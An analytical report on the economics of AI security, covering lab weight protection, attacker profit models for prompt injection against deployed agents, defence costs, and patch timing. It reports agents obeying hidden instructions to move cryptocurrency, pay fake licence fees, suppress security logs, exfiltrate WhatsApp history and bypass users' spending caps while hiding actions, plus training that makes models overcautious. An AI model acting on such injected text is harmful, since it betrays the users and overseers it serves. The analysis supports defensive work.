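Companies' public security commitments have fallen well short of the higher levels. According to IFP, Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that bring a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". RAND assumes that attackers at that level have a budget of about $10,000. IFP says OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

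IFP wrote this before companies revised their policies in 2026, so it may not match what they promise now. Brundage similarly said in early 2025 that some companies admitted they couldn't yet stop sophisticated state attackers but were working towards it, while others didn't aim to. He blamed competition, saying each company was doing only as much as it thought it could afford.

If RAND's timetable for SL3 is realistic, a company could add protection against insiders and organised criminals within a year, so it is hard to argue that SL2 is the most a company can feasibly promise. The case for not promising SL5 is stronger. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer both contributed to the SL5 Task Force's draft, so the companies are taking the problem seriously. But contributing doesn't commit either company to SL5, and the draft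 says that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

### Can anyone afford to keep states out?

Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think that AI companies can't protect their systems from capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees that a company with a lead of a few months can't accept a 50 per cent slowdown. Some traditional measures would be even worse. If every employee needed a security clearance, American companies would lose many of the foreign researchers they depend on, and their lead as a result.

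His answer is for companies to protect only the weights of a few important models, instead of trying to guard every research idea and product plan. He compares the weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic, which companies keep secure even though they use them constantly. He also expects costs to fall as governments and companies share research and publish secure designs.

Weights are harder to lock down than keys because researchers want to alter a model and study it from the inside, whereas a key does one narrow job and rarely changes. But weights are large enough for a cap on outgoing data to help protect them, unless compression removes most of that advantage. A cap would not protect a key, which a thief can copy in an instant.

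RAND's plan for a secure data centre has since strengthened Brundage's position, at least for finished models with a limited number of users. If the plan works as RAND expects, a government or company could protect such a model from nearly all state attackers with existing technology. Training is a harder case. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to train a model across several sites under their rules, and nobody has shown that a company can follow those rules and keep up with rivals. The doomers may be right about a company that wants to train, study and sell the same model at its usual speed.

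Such a company also gets less for its money, because rivals can still distill its model. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to do so. SL5 makes most sense for a model that the developer doesn't sell to the public, since the developer then loses few sales by putting it behind an air gap.

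## What attackers gain from deployed agents

Someone who hijacks one agent usually gains far less than someone who steals a frontier model's weights. But a single hidden instruction can reach thousands of agents for little more than the cost of reaching one, so small gains can add up to a profitable campaign.

### The attacker's profit

An attacker's expected profit from a campaign is

N × p × g − C

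where N is the number of sessions the attack reaches, p is the chance that it works in any one session, g is the average gain from a success, and C is the cost of the whole campaign. A session is one run of an agent on a task. The attacker breaks even when p equals C / (N × g).

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a web page that agents read in 100,000 sessions. Each success brings in $50, and the campaign costs $1,000. The attacker breaks even at a success rate of 0.02 per cent, or one success in 5,000 sessions. If a developer cuts the rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it stops nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, but the attacker still makes $4,000 in profit and has no reason to give up.

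Suppose another attacker wants data worth $1 million that one company's agent can read. Preparing the attack costs $20,000, and there is only one session, so N is 1. This attacker needs a success rate of at least 2 per cent to break even. Ebel and Mitra's threshold for deterrence is almost the same. The table shows the expected profit in both cases for these invented numbers.

| Chance of success | Planted web page | Targeted attack |
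|---|---|---|
| 10% | $499,000 | $80,000 |
| 1% | $49,000 | −$10,000 |
| 0.1% | $4,000 | −$19,000 |
| 0.01% | −$500 | −$19,900 |

A defence that lets through 1 per cent of attacks would deter the targeted attacker but leave the planted page very profitable.

Fast repair helps against the planted page because it reduces N. At a 1 per cent success rate, the page has to reach 2,000 sessions to cover its cost. If the sessions come evenly over 100 days, that takes two days, so the attacker loses $500 if the defender blocks the page after one day. At 0.1 per cent, the attacker needs 20,000 sessions, and the defender has 20 days to respond. Lowering the success rate therefore gives the defender more time, even when it doesn't deter the attacker by itself. Fast repair helps much less against the targeted attack, which may be over after a single session.

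A defence can also make attacks more expensive to develop. *SecPO* (2026) tests a method of training models to resist prompt injection. With this training, the average successful attack took 227 queries to the model instead of 109, and cost $34.90 instead of $5.92. The extra $29 would barely affect an attacker who reuses one injection in 100,000 sessions, but an attacker who had to develop a new injection for every $20 theft would lose money.

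### How access becomes money

C has to include the cost of turning access into money. Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that doing this is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so someone with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on by a method the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

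An agent that controls a cryptocurrency wallet makes theft easier because it can send money that no bank can recall. In May 2026, a thief took about $200,000 using Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that moves cryptocurrency in response to posts on X. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, the attacker sent Grok's wallet a digital membership pass that gave the wallet permission to make transfers. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and forward it to Bankrbot. The message was an order to transfer 3 billion tokens, which Bankrbot carried out.

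The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that Bankr, the company behind the agent, recovered 80 per cent of the stolen money. Bankr had previously stopped its agent from acting on Grok's replies, but had left this protection out of the latest version. It added a block after the theft. Later that month, Bankr confirmed that at least $170,000 had been taken from 14 wallets, and The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* attributes this loss to the same link between Grok and Bankrbot. A quick repair reduces the attacker's return only if it covers the whole flaw and stays in place after the next update.

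Attackers can also collect passwords and private data from agents, as in the NEAR AI breach. This information can be valuable for blackmail or further break-ins, but a thief has to search through it and find a buyer or a use for it, so g may be much lower than the harm to the victims.

Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. This wasn't a criminal attack, but criminals could send agents the same prompts.

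A stolen API key or hijacked agent also provides computing time that someone else pays for. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key themselves, but a thief could sell the access. Suppose a key allows $500 of use a day, and buyers will pay a tenth of that. The thief earns $1,050 if the owner takes three weeks to cancel the key but $50 if the owner takes a day, so fast repair removes nearly all the profit here.

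Attackers can also publish malicious add-ons that agents may install, such as libraries or "skills", which are packages of instructions and code for a particular task. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two scams on live websites. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, one site claimed to offer a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The site contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency, along with the code to do it. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories connected with similar websites. It suspected that the attacker kept the payments between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

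Finally, an agent that writes code may give an attacker a way into a company's systems. *SecPO* includes a laboratory attack in which text in a project's README file, which explains how to use the code, added an unrelated coding task to the repair the user had requested. If the new code contains a security hole and the company installs it, the attacker may be able to break in later. The user might not notice, because the agent may also complete the requested task, as it did in 75 of 140 successful attacks that the researchers examined across a wider set of tasks.

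| Source of gain | Case | Seen in use? | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payment | Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Yes | About $200,000, then at least $170,000 |
| Stolen data | NEAR AI breach, 2026 | Yes, through a software flaw | About 100 users and 18 agents |
| Computing time | Stolen API key, 2026 | Yes, for the thieves' own use | About three weeks |
| Fake add-on | requests-secure-v2 website | Yes, but with no known payment of the fee | Ten related repositories |
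| Entry through code | Instruction in a README file | No, a laboratory attack | Tests on a hardened open model |

### Attacks that influence a decision

Some attackers want an agent to approve something or make a choice in their favour. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 found the page on a live website but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-checking system.

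Customer service agents can also make costly decisions. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested prompt injections designed to profit from agents in several industries. About 56 per cent worked in airline support, 28 to 54 percentage points more than in the other industries. An airline that relied on the average success rate across all agents could therefore badly underestimate its risk.

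Another laboratory study, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), planted false reports in the news that trading agents read. One report could make an agent with $20,000 to invest place about $16,000 of orders, and the attacker could profit by trading first. The estimated profit was only about $10 per agent, but the attack would still be worthwhile if many agents read the same news, since the report costs almost nothing to write and each extra victim adds no cost. With 1,000 agents, the attacker would make about $10,000.

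### Why many feasible attacks never happen

Researchers keep finding new ways to attack agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. In tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps, according to *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026).

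In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked the same question about ordinary internet users. Most people reused passwords and ignored security advice, yet estimates suggested that criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5 per cent of users a year. They suggest this is because a mass attack has to make money on average over everyone it reaches. A weakness may be easy to exploit in one person's account but worthless to criminals because they can't cheaply find the people who have it.

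Suppose 1 per cent of a bank's customers use their dog's name as their password, and an attacker can automatically find the dog's name for 1 per cent of customers and the bank username for 1 per cent. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. If 100 criminals try the same attack, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money.

Their version of the profit formula also allows for frauds that someone else stops. If a bank or payment company blocks a share b of the successful thefts, the attacker's profit is

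(1 − b) × N × p × g − C

In the planted-page example with a 1 per cent success rate, a payment company that blocked 99 per cent of the thefts would cut the attacker's income from $50,000 to $500, which is less than the attack's $1,000 cost. The attack would become unprofitable even if the model were no harder to fool. Florêncio and Herley suggest that better fraud detection may be a bank's best security investment, since it protects careless customers as well as careful ones. This defence depends on being able to stop or reverse the payment, so it helps less with cryptocurrency or stolen data.

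Even when attacking agents is profitable, criminals won't do it if they can make more from ordinary phishing emails. Some attacks on agents may therefore become common only when easier attacks stop working.

### What laboratory success rates can predict

Zscaler's fake library allows an unusual comparison between a laboratory test and the live web. In the test, Zscaler gave an agent web access and a payment tool and ran it with 26 models, four of which (about 15 per cent) made the payment. Researchers who examined the attacker's real wallet found some payments, but none for the amount that the website requested.

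One likely reason is that few of the site's visitors were agents that could pay. Suppose the site gets 100,000 visits and the attack succeeds on 15 per cent of them, earning $3 each time. The attacker would make $45,000. If only 1 per cent of the visits came from agents with a payment tool, the attacker would make $450 and lose money on a campaign that cost $1,000. The 15 per cent laboratory rate would still be correct for those agents, but p in the attacker's formula, the success rate across all visits, would be 0.15 per cent.

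Spam shows a similar gap between experiments and real attacks. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) cites experiments in which 16 per cent of people fell for generic phishing and 72 per cent for targeted phishing. He contrasts these with real spam campaigns, which succeeded at most about four times per million messages. The difference is enormous, though the comparison is rough because the campaigns and the experiments used different tricks.

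Evidence from public web pages suggests that criminals had made little use of prompt injection by early 2026. Google searched monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages for suspicious phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the results, and had people check them. Most of the injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business, guide AI summaries, or keep agents away. Only a few tried to steal data, and those were fairly crude. But malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

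Unit 42 is more alarmed, and says attackers are "actively" weaponising prompt injection. It found live pages with instructions for agents to send money, reveal private information or delete data. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger. The two accounts can both be true, since there can be a few serious attempts among many harmless ones. But both studies count instructions on web pages, and don't measure how often agents obeyed them. Google's archive also leaves out most social media, where the Grok attack took place, and neither study covers injections sent in private emails.

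Laboratory success rates are likely to be more useful for predicting targeted attacks. Florêncio and Herley leave such attacks out of their model, along with attackers who want revenge or fame. If someone has already decided to attack a particular company's agent, the company can't rely on the attacker wasting money on thousands of poor targets, so it should take a 10 per cent success rate against its agent very seriously.

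Even a targeted attacker has to choose a target, though, and can't easily tell from outside what an agent can access. Suppose the attack in the $1 million example works 10 per cent of the time, but only one in ten of the companies that look promising has an agent that can read such valuable data. The overall chance of success is then 1 per cent, and the attacker loses an average of $10,000 per company. Herley suggests that defenders make good targets even harder to identify by creating decoys. For instance, a company could run agents that only appear to have access to valuable data.

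### Why the returns may rise

Giving an agent more permissions is the obvious way to make it a better target. An attacker gains very little by tricking an assistant that can only summarise an email, but one that can also make payments might send them thousands of dollars. In the Grok theft, an extra permission allowed a chatbot that could translate a message to help empty a wallet. Permissions increase g for each success, and in practice they also increase p, because more agents have something the attacker can use.

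An agent is more likely to encounter an attack on a longer unattended run. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains a malicious instruction. An agent that reads five pages has a 0.05 per cent chance of encountering one, while an agent that reads 200 has about a 2 per cent chance. If nobody is watching, the attacker also has more time to use the agent before someone notices.

Using the same model in many products could matter even more. Florêncio and Herley argue that a population with many different weaknesses may be safer than its individual members appear, because each weakness is too rare to exploit. Suppose the planted page works on 1 per cent of sessions with one type of agent and never on the others. If that type accounts for 1 per cent of the 100,000 sessions, the attacker makes $500 and loses money overall. If it accounts for half the sessions, the attacker makes $25,000. Companies can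 sell hundreds of different-looking agents that all depend on the same model, so one injection may work against many of them.

Attacks may become cheaper too. Florêncio and Herley's dog-name attack fails partly because researching a million people costs too much, but an attacker could now have an AI model do much of that research. Google expects prompt injection to become more common and more sophisticated because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and criminals are automating their operations.

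The more a mass attack succeeds, the more likely it is to be noticed. Herley points out that mass attacks are very visible, which attracts both defenders and rival criminals. An injection that works against hundreds of products gives hundreds of companies a chance to notice it, and the model's developer may then be able to protect them all with one fix.

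## What it costs to protect agents

A company can protect its agents by using a model trained to ignore injected instructions, scanning for attacks, limiting what the agents can do, keeping untrusted text from influencing their decisions, or asking a person to approve risky actions. All of these use computing power or staff time, but the largest loss can be the legitimate work that a defence delays or blocks. *A Survey on Agentic Security*, which covers 274 papers, found that no defence did well on every measure and that stronger protection consistently made agents slower and more expensive to run.

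### Training the model

A developer can train a model on thousands of practice tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data, and reward it for doing what the user asked instead. The developer pays for this training once, and it doesn't slow down each task with a separate check. But the model may become too cautious and abandon the user's task whenever the data looks suspicious.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't always protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was weak. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection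 in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The researchers suspect that the tools mostly found new wordings for a few tricks.

The researchers then rewarded the attacking tool for finding new techniques, and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks. The retrained model completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 62 per cent for the original, so protection doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

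Those 250 rewrites are a much harder test than a list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and tried again. One program ran 32 sessions of five tries for each task and learned from the results. They also held a contest with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

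Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their creators' reports, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a failure rate of 2 per cent against the known attacks in a standard test and 96 per cent against adaptive ones. People in the contest beat every challenge. On a smaller set that allowed a direct comparison, the best human attempts beat all the challenges and an automated search beat 69 per cent.

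Some newer models are much harder to fool. In July 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5 in its system card, the report a developer releases with a new model. An attacking program had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 7.03 per cent against the previous version, Opus 4.8. It still succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The program had practised on older models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might have done better.

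### Scanning for attacks

A company can also add a classifier, a separate model that labels text or actions as safe or suspicious. An input classifier might read an email before the agent acts on it, while an output classifier might check a payment before it goes through. Every check takes time and computing power.

A defence called MELON roughly doubles the computing bill because it runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the data. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, an instruction in the data probably caused it. Nasr and colleagues still beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked. When they used that knowledge to tell the agent to ignore the injected instructions if it was only summarising, they succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

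The injections got past three of four ordinary classifiers more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time. One successful injection looked like a routine office note. It said that company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A classifier strict enough to block that note would probably block many real office notes.

Blocking an attack can also remove data the agent needs. The classifier PromptGuard discards the entire email or document it flags. In one test that Help Net Security describes, an agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16 per cent of users' tasks while under attack.

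Anthropic has had better results with auto mode, a setting that combines an input classifier with one that blocks dangerous actions. It tested auto mode on 129 browser scenarios, using attacks by professional red-teamers with ten attempts at each scenario. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with Opus 5 and 81 with Opus 4.8. With auto mode, they succeeded in none with Opus 5 and one with Opus 4.8. It isn't clear whether the red-teamers designed their attacks to get past auto mode, and these results don't include how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions.

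Protection depends heavily on the quality of the classifiers. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic found that 8.0 per cent of attacks worked on Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 per cent with its original safeguards, and 1.4 per cent with improved ones.

### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate classifier can be expensive when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, 100 of which are malicious. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It therefore catches 99 attacks and raises about 50,000 false alarms. If a person reviews every alarm at a cost of $1, the company spends about $50,100 a day, or $506 for each attack it stops.

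Reviewing the alarms at one minute each would take more than 100 full-time employees. Only one in every 506 alarms would be a real attack, so reviewers might start approving everything out of boredom. If they missed half of the real attacks, the cost of each attack stopped would double to $1,012.

| Change to the classifier | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Cost per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
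| None | 50,000 | 99 | $506 |
| Catches 99.9% of attacks | 50,000 | 99.9 | $501 |
| Wrongly flags only 0.05% of legitimate actions | 5,000 | 99 | $52 |
| Checks only the riskiest 1% of actions, which include all the attacks | 500 | 99 | $6 |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten cuts the cost by nearly the same factor, while catching more attacks barely changes it. If a successful attack does $100 of damage on average, the original system costs more than it saves, unless it also deters attackers. If the average damage is $10,000, the system saves far more than it costs.

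The cost also depends on how common attacks are. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the security company Check Point detected injected instructions in nearly 1 per cent of the prompts it observed. If 1 per cent of the 10 million actions were malicious, the original classifier would catch 99,000 attacks at a cost of $1.50 each. But a classifier with a 0.5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 50,000 actions a day even if nobody was attacking, so a company can't estimate the number of attacks from detections alone.

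### Limiting what an agent can do

The software around a model can restrict which tools it uses, whom it contacts and how much it spends. These limits still hold when an attacker manipulates the model, because the wording of an email cannot change the permissions set in the software.

Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* describes a company that used agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Hackers used a free-text field in their web requests to tell an agent not to record activity from their address for the next ten minutes, and it obeyed. If the agent had been able to read the logs but not change what went into them, the trick would have failed without the company needing to detect it.

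Limits like this cost little if the agent rarely needs the missing permission. In the false-alarm example, suppose all 100 attacks try to pay a new recipient, so the company bans its agents from paying new recipients. Employees then have to make the legitimate payments to new recipients themselves, at $5 each. If there are 1,000 such payments a day, the ban costs $5,000, or $50 for each attack it stops. If there are 20,000, it costs $1,000 per attack, about twice as much as the classifier. The ban is cheaper than the classifier if it blocks fewer than about 10,000 legitimate payments a day.

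Anthropic warns that injections are especially dangerous when an agent can both read private information and act for the user, so a company can also keep private data and outside communication apart. One agent could read the inbox but not send anything outside the company, while another could browse the web without access to the inbox. An employee who wanted a supplier researched and a reply sent would then have to pass information between the two agents.

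Attackers can still misuse the permissions an agent keeps. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," a researcher at the security company Ox told Infosecurity Magazine in *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested a hidden instruction that told an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Marking a message as read looks harmless, and most email assistants need to do it, but in this case it could cause the user to miss the deadline.

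### Separating instructions from data

The cheapest way to separate instructions from data is to label them. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both add little text to the model's input, but nothing forces the model to follow the labels. Nasr and colleagues found that known attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

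A stricter design enforces the separation with ordinary software. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier if it is under $500.

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan: read the amount, check that it is under $500, and pay the supplier.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns a single number.
3. Ordinary software checks the number and sends the payment to the account already on file.

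A hidden instruction to forward password-reset links would now do nothing, because the invoice can't add a step to the plan. But a different hidden instruction could still make the second model return the wrong number, so a dishonest supplier might get $499 for a $50 invoice.

This design can't handle a request like "deal with this morning's mail", because the agent has to read the messages before it can decide what to do. Doing such tasks another way may cost more than the extra computing. As an invented example, suppose a company's agents handle a million tasks a day, the second model adds one cent to each, and the design can't handle 5 per cent of them. The extra computing costs $10,000 a day. If employees have to do the 50,000 tasks the design can't handle, at $1 each, that adds $50,000 a day. A company whose agents do the same few jobs every day might lose almost nothing.

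Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that isolate untrusted text, because they doubt that training alone will be enough. They found that one attack template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Asking a person

An agent can also ask its user before it does something risky. This works well when the user can easily see what is wrong, such as a payment to a stranger. Answering takes the user's time, though. If 10,000 employees each answer 20 requests a day and spend ten seconds on each, they spend about 556 hours a day. At $60 an hour, that costs about $33,000 a day. If each employee gets only one request a day, the cost falls to about $1,700, and employees are probably more likely to read the request.

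A user's approval gives little protection if the attacker controls what the user sees. In 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs built a fake tool that offered a random fact of the day, according to SmarterArticles. Its description contained hidden instructions for the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker, using a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved. The user saw what looked like an ordinary message.

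Checking the agent's work afterwards is difficult too, because records of its actions are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively, according to Dziemian and colleagues. A company can make approval more reliable by having the payment software show the actual recipient and amount, instead of the agent's description of them.

### Why one attempt is a poor guide

Attackers can try again after a failure. If each of n independent attempts has probability p of working, as in Ebel and Mitra's game, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 0.5 per cent of the time would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The next table compares this formula with test results from Anthropic, The Decoder and VentureBeat. The tests differ, so only the last three rows can be compared with one another.

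| Model | First attempt | More attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The real figures are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, but they are still several times higher than the success rate for one attempt. Safeguards lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts, but only to 57.1 per cent.

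*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. When the organisers reused a selection of the attacks, most models failed almost every test within ten tries.

The later competition run by Dziemian and colleagues drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. They found 8,648 successful attacks for a prize pool of $40,000, or less than $5 in prize money each.

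These attackers could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the organisers treat their results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. But a real attacker can practise first. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who finds such an attack in private may therefore have about an even chance of success on the first try against a real victim whose agent is in a similar situation, which is far higher than the 0.5 per cent average.

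An attacker who has to practise on the victim's own agent runs the risk of discovery. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of raising an alarm that ends the campaign. The attacker keeps going until either an attempt works or the alarm sounds, so the chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying until stopped eventually succeeds 33 per cent of the time when the company detects and stops the attacker after 1 per cent of failed attempts, but only 5 per cent of the time when it does so after 10 per cent. A company can therefore gain a lot from noticing failed attacks, even if it can't make the model any harder to fool.

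The success rate of attacks on a model also depends heavily on the test. In a one-week contest where people competed for prizes, Anthropic found that 0.19 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.8 worked. In its browser test, 31.5 per cent of attempts worked on the same model without safeguards. A company that plans to use a browser agent could make an expensive mistake by relying on the contest figure. VentureBeat notes that other developers don't publish a breakdown by type of use.

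### Can prompt injection be solved?

Opus 5's results have led some people to hope that prompt injection is nearly solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios a big deal, particularly because OpenAI had admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

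Others think companies should assume that some attacks will always work. Five experts from security companies told Clubic in October that no model was infallible and that companies had to build security around the AI. Their employers sell that kind of security and Anthropic sells Opus 5, so each side has a commercial interest in its own position.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that anyone can stop every attack. Majumdar and Chavan cite a proof by a researcher named Vassilev that no fixed set of safeguards can do so. They respond that companies can keep updating their safeguards. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and testers have at least a chance ε of finding each unfixed one in every round of testing. If every fix works and lasts, the defender has at least a 1 − δ chance of fixing them all within

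ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds. With 10,000 possible attacks and a 1 per cent chance of finding each one, the defender can be 95 per cent sure of finishing within about 1,220 rounds. But if agents keep gaining new tools and reading longer documents, new attacks become possible too. The defender can then fix any particular attack eventually, but there may always be another one left.

The sceptics are probably right that nobody will solve prompt injection completely, but a company doesn't need a complete solution if it can make attacks unprofitable. The planted web page in the earlier example cost $1,000 and broke even at a success rate of 0.02 per cent. If it worked 0.2 per cent of the time, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5, the attacker would still make $9,000. If a payment company also blocked nine out of ten of the thefts, the attacker would only break even.

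Auto mode might achieve the same thing without the payment company, but Anthropic's test was too small to show it. A tester would need about 15,000 independent attempts with no successes to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate was below 0.02 per cent. Anthropic made 1,290 attempts, and ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent.

Making a targeted attack unprofitable is harder when the agent can reach something very valuable. In the earlier example, an attacker spent $20,000 trying to steal data worth $1 million and needed a 2 per cent chance of success to break even. If that money bought 15 attempts, and the test results applied, the attacker would break even against Opus 5 and make an average of $180,000 against GPT-5.6 Sol. A better model would help, but the company could also limit what the agent can read. If each session gave access to only $10,000 worth of data,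 the attacker would lose $10,000 even if the attack worked every time.

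## How fast flaws are exploited and repaired

Some attacks will get past any defence, so the damage depends on how soon the defender repairs the flaw that let them in. In the ordinary software that AI systems run on, attackers often start using a serious flaw within days, while companies typically take weeks to install the fix. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once, but it is much harder to tell whether the repair has worked than it is with ordinary software.

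### The exposure window

Suppose a supplier releases a program with a flaw on 1 January. A researcher finds the flaw on 1 March, and the supplier publishes a fix on 1 April. Attackers have a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) by 5 April. A company that uses the program installs the fix on 14 May.

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw that a system's owner hasn't yet repaired. Here it runs from 5 April to 14 May, or 39 days. The flaw had existed for three months before that, but no attacker knew how to use it. If attackers had discovered it on their own and built an exploit by 25 March, it would have been a zero-day and the window would have lasted 50 days. The company would have had no fix to install for the first seven of those days.

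### Days to exploit, weeks to repair

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, measures the time from a patch's publication to the first known attack on the flaw. A negative number means the attack came first. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects Mandiant's figures.

| Year | Average time from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
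| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

Prompt patching can still protect a company when the average time from patch to exploitation is minus seven days. Suppose attackers exploited four flaws 40 days before the patch and six others 15 days after it. The average would be minus seven days, but a company that always patched within two weeks would have been safe from six of the ten.

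The figures also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploited. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, but these were only about 0.8 per cent of the number disclosed. A company that can't patch everything quickly can therefore gain a lot by first patching the flaws most likely to be attacked.

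Companies are struggling to patch even the flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of these flaws. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that the median time to patch one fully had risen from 32 days to 43, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations patched only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent a year earlier.

The main problem seems to be the number of flaws. Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations repaired 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30 per cent more than the year before. But the total rose from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they repaired fell from about 17 to 12 per cent. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's catalogue to patch, up from 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. CPO Magazine notes that Verizon's data end in October 2025, so they don't reflect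 this year's advances in AI.

The next table combines the two delays to show the share of companies still unpatched when the exploit is ready, assuming that half patch within the median time, half of the rest within the same time again, and so on.

| Exploit ready after | Median patch time of 43 days | 7 days | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 36% | 0.2% | Almost none |
| 32 days | 60% | 4% | Almost none |
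| 4 days | 94% | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 day | 98% | 91% | 25% |

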